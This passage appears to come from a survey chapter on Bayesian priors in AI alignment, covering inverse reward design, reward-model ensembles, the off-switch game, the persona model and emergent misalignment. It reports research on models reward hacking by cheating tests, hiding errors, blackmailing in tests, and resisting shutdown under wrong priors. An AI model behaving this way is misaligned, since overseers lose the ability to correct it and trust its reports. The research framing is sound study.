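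Another option is to change the strength of the prior. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) raise the reference policy's probabilities to a power α before combining them with the reward. They prove that this is the same as adding a multiple of the reference policy's log probability to the reward, which is the exchange described earlier. In the three-answer example at β = 1, setting α = 2 cuts the worthless answer's share from 41% to 0.01%, but it also cuts the share of the second answer, the best of the three, from 14% to 3%.

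Wang and colleagues choose the weights using 200 questions with known answers. On science questions with an artificial reward, the method gave the reward a negative weight when the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, treating a high score as evidence against an answer. On school maths problems, they combined the probabilities from four language models. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 60.1% when the weakest model supplied the candidate answers, but only from 81.5% to 83.9% when the strongest did. The method relies on the known answers to correct both the prior and the reward, so it can only be as good as those examples.

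## Placing a prior on the reward function

A designer can also keep a reward and put the prior on the reward function. In the dosing example, the software would then treat the sensor score only as evidence of what the hospital wants, and would remain uncertain about how to score a large dose for a child.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for a designer who writes a reward with particular environments in mind. In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward doesn't account for lava because her training maps contain none. A robot that follows this reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

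Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they had in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Dividing by the total over every reward the designer could have written makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

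Suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one favouring dirt and one favouring grass, and wrote the dirt reward. If dirt is truly better, the dirt reward produces behaviour worth 1 and the grass reward produces behaviour worth 0. With β = 2, she would write the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If grass is truly better by the same amount, she would write the dirt reward with probability 12%. Her choice is therefore evidence that dirt is better, with a likelihood ratio of about seven to one.

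Two candidate true rewards can agree about dirt and grass but score a lava cell at −6 and +6. No training route crosses lava, so V is the same under both, and the written reward doesn't favor either one. Their relative odds stay the same as in the prior, just as the odds for the two dosing functions did after a million adult records.

The robot still has to decide what to do with this uncertainty. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to lava scores of −6, 0 and +6, and a shortcut across one lava cell saves 2 points of travel. The average lava score is 0, so a planner that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a planner uses only the average of the posterior and so ignores the uncertainty. Their planner instead chooses the route with the best worst case. At worst, the shortcut scores 4 points less than going around, so the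 robot goes around.

In the hospital example, worst-case planning would avoid giving a child doses above M as long as one plausible reward function penalised them. But some plausible reward function might penalise every dose for a child, so the software needs a safe option to compare with, such as calling a doctor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced the same problem, because worst-case planning depends on which behaviour is assigned zero reward. Of the three reference points they tried, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

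### The lava experiment

They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain type, or two sensors that agreed on every training cell but not on lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers per cell and had no built-in lava detector.

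Robots using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, since the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The experiment involved no human designers, so it doesn't test whether people make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. In the example above, it would go around the new terrain even if that terrain were truly worth +6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a giant pot of gold as an example of such a surprise, and they expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential.

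Later work gathers more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them into one posterior. It assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent, which fails if she forgets the same thing every time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) narrows the posterior by asking the designer questions. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments that would help determine the true reward. This addresses the original problem most directly, because a designer who sees a map with lava will probably remember to penalise lava. But someone still has to give the system a way to generate such maps.

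### Learning from demonstrations and earlier tasks

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, also keeps a posterior over rewards, but updates it on behaviour. It treats a demonstration as more probable under rewards that score it highly. Paediatric overdoses in the hospital's records would distort its posterior, as they distorted the dosing prior. A written reward avoids that error but depends on the designer's skill.

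The two methods are mathematically close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that one can approximate inverse reward design by training on the written reward and treating the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations. A larger β means more imaginary demonstrations, and so more trust in the designer.

Both methods need a prior over rewards, and a designer may not know how to write one. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) learned the prior from other tasks. Their method looks for starting weights that let a reward network train for a few steps on a few demonstrations of a task and then explain further demonstrations of it. For a linear model, stopping after a few steps gives the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights. They call this equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

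They trained the system on 1,004 household tasks in simulated homes, such as taking a cup to the bedroom, then gave it five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often an optimal policy for the learned reward succeeded.

| Method | New tasks, familiar houses | New tasks, new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Learning the reward from scratch | 65.4% | 76.5% |
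| Ordinary pretraining on the earlier tasks | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Learned prior, before any demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Learned prior | 77.3% | 82.6% |

Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks gave worse results than starting from scratch, so the benefit came from preparing the network to adapt. In a simpler navigation test, learning from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations, as expected, since a prior matters less as data accumulates. The method assumes that new tasks resemble the earlier ones. A prior learned from adult care would carry over whatever the adult tasks had in common, including any habit that is wrong for children.

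### Why inverse reward design is hard to scale

The main obstacle is computing a sum over every reward the designer could have written. To compute it exactly, the software has to work out what behaviour each of those rewards would have produced. With 1,000 possible rewards, it must solve 1,000 planning problems to interpret one reward. This is feasible on a small grid but not for a language model, where a single training run takes a lot of compute. Treating the written reward as demonstrations replaces this sum with one over all possible behaviours.

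The experiments also used rewards that were linear in the features, and the method works only if the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would represent the designer's wishes well. Their simple error model also doesn't allow for systematic mistakes, which people often make.

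### Reward-model ensembles

For language models, developers use an approximation that takes less compute. They train several reward models on the same human judgements, with different random seeds, and combine their scores. Each model is one reward function that fits the judgements, so the group acts as a rough sample from a posterior.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on judgements like those in training. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. The training judgements had left much of the reward undetermined, just as the training maps had left the reward for lava undetermined.

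Combining five reward models worked better than using one. On a summarisation task scored by a still larger reward model, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained differently. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement usually did no better than taking the mean, so most of the benefit came from averaging out individual errors rather than from caution where the models disagreed.

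The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. Only about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gives a model fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The reward models then disagree little about these answers, even though a warning would be most useful there.

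*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) accounts for both results. It analyses the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ. Under this policy, an answer overrated by 1 point becomes about 7 times too likely relative to a correctly scored one at λ = 0.5, and about 55 times at λ = 0.25.

They then prove that, if the reward models are independent draws whose average error is zero for every answer, the policy trained on their mean approaches the policy trained on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the best policy for the biased reward. For example, if individual errors are about 1 point and the shared bias is 1 point, averaging 100 models reduces the individual errors to about 0.1 points but leaves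 the bias at 1.

The guarantee is weak when optimisation is strong. It contains a constant that, for rewards between −1 and 1, can be as large as 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. These figures are worst cases, and the paper includes no experiments with ensembles, so it explains the pattern but does not show how many models a developer would need.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another use of disagreement is to trust a reward less wherever it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among five estimates of an action's value with disagreement among three annotators about its reward. With the paper's settings, an action's score is

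average value / (1 + model disagreement + annotator disagreement)

where each disagreement is a standard deviation. An action with a value of 4 and disagreements of 1 and 0.6 scores 1.5, so it loses to an action with a value of 3 and disagreements of 0.1 and 0.2, which scores 2.3.

The main test was a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave 4 points but counted as harmful. In the largest grid, ordinary deep Q-learning visited traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes, and the discounted version visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Three more conservative learning methods did no better than ordinary Q-learning.

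A further comparison separated the parts of the method:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

Singha attributes the four remaining visits to "spurious agreement", where all the value estimates wrongly converge on the trap's reward. The annotators' disagreement corrected this, but Singha simulated the annotators and gave one of them five times as much noise at traps as elsewhere. The experiment therefore assumed that people disagree most where the reward is wrong. In Eisenstein and colleagues' results, the reward models agreed about lists and long summaries, so a method like this would have discounted the rewards for those outputs very little.

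The discounted agent may also have learned to avoid traps without learning to reach the goal. In the small grid, each of up to 40 steps subtracted 0.1 points, and the agent's average true return at the end of training was −4.0. An agent would earn the same return by using all 40 steps and never reaching the goal, although the paper describes the agent as converging on it. If the agent did fail to reach the goal, this is the pot-of-gold problem again, since an agent can avoid every doubtful reward by doing nothing useful. Training also required two to three times as much computation.

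### Can simplicity separate wants from mistakes?

All these methods need assumptions about the people who supply the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a very general prior that favours simple explanations can't supply those assumptions.

We can describe a person as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose a doctor never gives a child a dose above M. The doctor may want to protect children and plan well, want to harm children but always pick the action that serves this aim worst, or have no aims and follow fixed habits. All three explanations predict the same doses for every patient, so no amount of observation can separate them. Without further assumptions, whatever policy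 a system adopts, the observations leave open some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

A simplicity prior measures each explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the behaviour if it has one more instruction, to run the planner. The "fixed habits" explanation needs little more than the behaviour itself, so it is always among the shortest. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the malevolent but incompetent doctor is about as simple as the benevolent, competent one.

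Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still have very different prior probabilities, because ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less probable. But the choice of programming language can produce a difference of that size in either direction, so there is no reason to expect the true explanation to have the higher prior. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the fixed-habits one, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. They support this conjecture by pointing to the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

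They reply that this is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A designer can write such assumptions into the prior. Inverse reward design already includes one, that β is positive. If β were −2, the designer would tend to write rewards that work badly, and her preference for dirt would be seven-to-one evidence for grass. No one can tell from her written rewards alone which sign is right. Almost anyone would accept a positive β, but assumptions about particular biases are harder to agree on.

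### When beliefs about the reward are wrong

*AISC team report*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project on optimisation with uncertain goals, concludes that if the designer does supply a detailed prior, maximising expected utility is the right procedure, provided the beliefs about utility are well calibrated. The highest-scoring action on the proxy often scores so well partly because of a chance error in its favour. A calibrated agent expects this and corrects for it.

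A variant of the report's example shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose true values follow a standard Gaussian, and the proxy adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 for most actions but 5 for one action in 100. The agent can't tell which scores are unreliable. The table compares the true expected value at each proxy score with the estimate of an agent that believes only one score in a million is unreliable.

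| Proxy score | True expected value | Miscalibrated agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 4.05 |

A calibrated agent would choose an action with a score of 3 over one with a score of 6, but the miscalibrated agent chooses the 6 and gets almost nothing. The two agents differ so little at a score of 3 that ordinary experience would hardly reveal the mistake.

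The report describes this as Goodhart's law returning one level up, because the agent's estimated belief is now a proxy for the ideal one. Adding beliefs about the beliefs only moves the problem up another level. Abram Demski had earlier argued that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the milder kind of Goodhart's law, where high scores reflect lucky errors, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The AISC team still hopes that uncertainty reduces the damage, since the estimated belief may be closer to the ideal than the raw proxy was. The table weakly supports this, since the agent's estimate of 4.05 is below the proxy score of 6.

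### Accepting correction

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a system a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and decides correctly nine times in ten, waiting has an expected value of 5.7, so the robot should wait and let the person decide.

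This reasoning fails if the prior excludes the truth. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 9 from waiting, because it thinks the person will wrongly stop it one time in ten. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot has to treat this as one of those mistakes, even if the true value is −20. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes this objection to Carey, who showed that an agent with a wrong prior over a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

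Giving every possibility a token probability would satisfy Cromwell's rule but wouldn't be enough in this example, because the robot prefers to wait only if it gives the harmful possibility a probability above 1 in 19. The threshold also depends on how reliable the robot thinks people are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs about utility and finds that deference depends essentially on how the agent's confidence in its own decision compares with its confidence in the person's. More uncertainty also has a drawback, because *The Off-Switch Game* predicts a trade-off between how much value a system can produce and how strongly it is inclined to accept oversight.

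Even a correct prior protects the off switch only while the person is the robot's sole source of information about the reward. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn about the reward, and then decide for itself what to do. *The Veto Variable* also conjectures that agents with settled goals are more typical in practice than uncertain ones, though it acknowledges rival views. The hospital would be safer with a stop button that cuts power to the pump whatever the software has inferred about the reward.

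## Pretraining data as a prior over a language model's behaviour

The priors over rewards in the previous section came from designers or earlier tasks, but a language model gets most of its prior from text. In pretraining, a network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training, which includes example conversations and reinforcement learning, then turns it into an assistant. What the network learned in pretraining still matters, because a KL penalty can keep the assistant close to the pretrained model.

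### Characters as hypotheses

To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments, a network has to model the people in them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining therefore teaches it a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Marks et al. predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply it contains. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

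This amounts to a prior over functions in the form of a mixture:

p(f) = Σ p(c) × Π p(f(x) | x, c)

The sum runs over characters c and the product over prompts x. Because the character is uncertain, the answers to different prompts depend on each other, so a reply about code can change the probability of a reply about medicine. A kernel links different inputs in a similar way.

Suppose the hospital trains a model to write software for its insulin pumps and rewards it whenever the code passes a set of tests. The model has learned two characters, either of which might cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The careful character has a prior probability of 99%, cheats 2% of the time and hides errors from staff 1% of the time. The careless one has a prior probability of 1%, cheats 60% of the time and hides errors 40% of the time. The careless character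 is therefore 30 times more likely to cheat. The table treats each rewarded case of cheating as an observation of the Assistant.

| Rewarded cases of cheating | Careful character | Careless character | Chance of hiding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 36% |

The hospital rewarded only test results, but the model became much more likely to hide errors. Suppose instead that the prompt had asked for code that cheats, to check whether the hospital's reviewers would notice. If the careful character complies 90% of the time and the careless one 95%, two rewarded cases raise the careless character's probability only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

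The direction of the update depends on which characters the pretraining text made likely. Well-meaning programmers who know little about security also write unsafe code. If they dominate the prior, training on unsafe code should produce an incompetent assistant rather than a malicious one. Nobody can read these probabilities off the text, so it is easier to explain results with the persona model than to predict them.

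### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the replies did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

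Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports misalignment after training on incorrect advice, with slightly more from subtle errors than from cartoonish ones. This difference fits the persona model if cartoonish errors could also come from someone joking. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to 168 unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that over 95% of the open model OLMo 3 7B's answers were aligned before it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and that more than 40% were misaligned afterward.

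There is good evidence that the bad character comes from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) separated the internal activity of four open models into recognisable features and found that training on bad data strengthened those for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Amplifying individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for personas emerge early in pretraining and remain stable.

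*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this more directly. It identifies a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made the misalignment worse. Bayes' rule would predict this, because a character who is dishonest only about medicine would not give bad replies on four subjects.

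Good behaviour can also generalise. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) started with a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on safe replies about harassment and illegal activity. The model also became safer in categories excluded from the training data, although the size of the effect depended on the ethical outlook the replies expressed.

### The same data with an explicit request

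Betley and others also trained models on the same flawed code, but with users who gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. This supports the persona model, because the code was the same and only what it implied about the writer had changed.

However, some misalignment remained. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the questions as class materials, with wording like that in the training prompts, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

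Developers use a similar method called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable or expected, then removes the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the behaviour rarely appears by default, but that related instructions can still bring it out. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. The inoculated model gave the name nearly every time when the instruction was present, and sometimes even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

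Diluting bad data can hide misalignment in the same way. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Helpful conversations are evidence against a character that is always harmful, but not against one that is harmful only when code is involved. For the same reason, the adult records did not determine the dose for children.

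Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 conversations, the rate with the code template was only 0.41%, but this was still about ten times the rate without the template. A hospital that tests its model only with ordinary questions could miss the remaining problem.

### Changing what the text says about AI

If a model learns bad characters from stories about villains, developers could add stories about good characters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. Each question in the two test sets offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set but not those in the second.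 The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations that the documents didn't cover. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training achieved most of the benefit, so a developer can try this method without retraining a model from scratch. The added documents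 lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs ended post-training less misaligned than the ordinary model, which a simple shift in the prior doesn't explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Training on documents about aligned AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. The study's post-training used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, but not the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that frontier developers use.

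Later experiments added reinforcement learning, and the results depended on what the reward favoured. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. This text cut the model's blackmail rate in a test from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but the training tasks rewarded harmlessness, which the text also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where the training tasks encourage it.

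They also found signs that a model relies on its pretraining in situations its safety training doesn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic had trained the Claude character to behave well, but the model still drew its expectations about other AIs largely from web text and fiction.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the reward was roughly neutral with respect to alignment. OpenAI trained versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini on the documents from Tice and colleagues during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It then applied reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the version trained on documents about aligned AIs still did best and the one trained on documents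 about misaligned AIs did worst, but the gaps were smaller than before. In more realistic conversations, both kinds of document improved behaviour by similar amounts on most tests. When the models acted as agents, neither kind made a significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests the documents may mainly have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which would explain why those about misaligned AIs also helped.

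*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how much contrary evidence such a prior can withstand. In its experiments, models assigned ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. The researchers first trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (pieces of text) about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples where the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

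This is less surprising under Bayes' rule, because examples that fit both motives equally well leave the odds unchanged, so all the evidence comes from the 164 others. If each were ten times more probable from a profit-seeker, they would multiply the odds for profit by 10¹⁶⁴. A prior written in text is therefore easy to override with a few bad examples that all favour the same motive. The override was also hard to detect in conversation, because the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

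Reinforcement learning weakened the prior even without contrary examples. After training on ambiguous examples, a Gemma model that had read about the charter was 34 percentage points more likely to follow it than a control model. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases, the gap was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. These models answered without reasoning first. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. A simple Bayesian update can't explain why the prior weakened, because the reward didn't distinguish between the motives.

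The charter text was also a weak substitute for examples. When post-training demonstrated only five of the seven rules, charter text covering all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A designer who relies on text to cover cases without examples should expect partial coverage at best.

The hardest test rewarded a model for cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model came to approve of hacking and defended this view in debate. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. If the documents had changed what cheating implied about the Assistant, learning to cheat should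 have done little harm to the model's other behaviour.

Instead, the models became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents. Their training runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models trained without the documents. Explicitly telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations more easily than remove old ones, such as the one between cheating and bad character. In a separate test, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views did adopt those views when they learned to hack. A model's stated views are therefore a poor check on whether its prior has changed in the way the designer intended.

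### Why simple functions start with an advantage

A network's prior comes from its architecture as well as its training text, because the architecture also favours some functions over others. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If its three parameters are independent standard Gaussians, there is a 55% chance that its output is the same for all inputs, although only two of the 16 possible functions are constant. The chance that it always outputs 0 is 27.7%, while the chance that it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 is 1.5%.

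Suppose the hospital wants this unit to sound an alarm when a patient's glucose is low and the pump is still running. The training data cover every combination except that one, and the right output in all of them is 0. Two functions fit the data, one that never sounds the alarm and one that sounds it only for the missing combination. About 95% of random parameter settings that fit the data never sound the alarm. The preference for a simple function often helps a network generalise, but here it favours the wrong output when the alarm is needed.

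*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that the same thing happens in large networks, because many more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Ordinary training doesn't draw parameters at random, though. It uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of data. The stronger claim is that SGD nevertheless finds each function about as often as random sampling would among settings that fit the data:

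P_SGD(f | D) ≈ P_B(f | D)

The left side is the probability that training ends at function f, and the right side is the Bayesian posterior under random parameters. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated both for a range of architectures and datasets, using a Gaussian process for the right side. The two estimates correlated closely, and the posterior strongly favoured simple functions with low error. The paper concludes that this built-in bias, rather than anything special about SGD, is the main reason large networks generalise.

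Two probabilities can correlate closely without being equal. The 2018 paper discusses possible cases where SGD departs from random sampling, and the 2020 paper recognises that the optimiser and batch size can affect the result. Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks sampled from the posterior did much worse on heavily pixelated images than a single trained network, which is evidence against reading the claim literally. The claim seems reasonable as a rough account of why networks prefer simple functions, but too imprecise to predict what a particular model will do on unfamiliar inputs.

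### How much the character explains

On a literal reading, fine-tuning a language model is conditioning, and each training example updates a distribution over characters by Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues consider this view somewhat too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would get a task it preferred; if tails, it would get a harmful one. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about the coin as well as the Assistant's replies.

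The character may not account for all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour. Views range from the network only simulating the Assistant, with no goals of its own, to the network having its own goals and using the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility. For example, a model might have learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character is lying, so a check for dishonest characters would not detect the deception.

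Marks and colleagues leave the question open. They argue that post-training probably reuses the characters learned in pretraining because this is a simple way to produce the required behaviour. But reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that mastered chess and Go without training on human games. Enough of it might therefore produce goals that belong to no character, a possibility that also matters for hypotheses with goals of their own.

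Some critics instead expect reinforcement learning to gradually distort the Assistant until it resembles no character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona model became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible that it will. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good character, and OpenAI reports that adding a small share of training on beneficial traits improved alignment more broadly. But the designer is then relying on a reward again to identify the right behaviour.

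## How people's intentions are elicited and turned into priors

Every prior so far has depended on knowledge that someone had to supply. The hospital's designer may know how to write a Gaussian process but not how much insulin a ten-year-old needs. The doctors know that, but few could express it as a probability distribution. Prior elicitation means getting this knowledge from experts and turning it into a prior. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s.

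### Asking an expert

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that usually involves two people, an expert who knows the subject and an analyst who asks the questions and fits the distribution. Suppose the analyst wants a prior for the dose that a ten-year-old with a certain glucose reading will need. The doctor gives a few quantiles, values that the dose has a stated chance of falling below. The doctor might say that the dose is equally likely to be above or below 3 units, with a one-in-four chance of being below 2.4 and a one-in-four chance of being above 3.8.

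The analyst then fits a distribution to the expert's answers. A Gaussian has only two parameters, so it rarely matches three answers exactly, and the analyst chooses the closest fit. Here that Gaussian has a mean of 3.07 and a standard deviation of 1.04. Analysts deliberately ask for more answers than they need to define the distribution, because a compromise between slightly inconsistent answers tends to represent the expert better.

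A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the dose is Gaussian, fits just as well, since both distributions reproduce the doctor's three answers to within 0.1 units. But the chance of a dose above 6 units is about 1 in 425 under the Gaussian and 1 in 46 under the log-normal, a large difference for anyone setting a safety limit. The analyst should therefore show the doctor these probabilities and fit again if the doctor objects. Mikkola and colleagues warn that people find very small probabilities hard to judge, so this check is least reliable for rare, dangerous cases.

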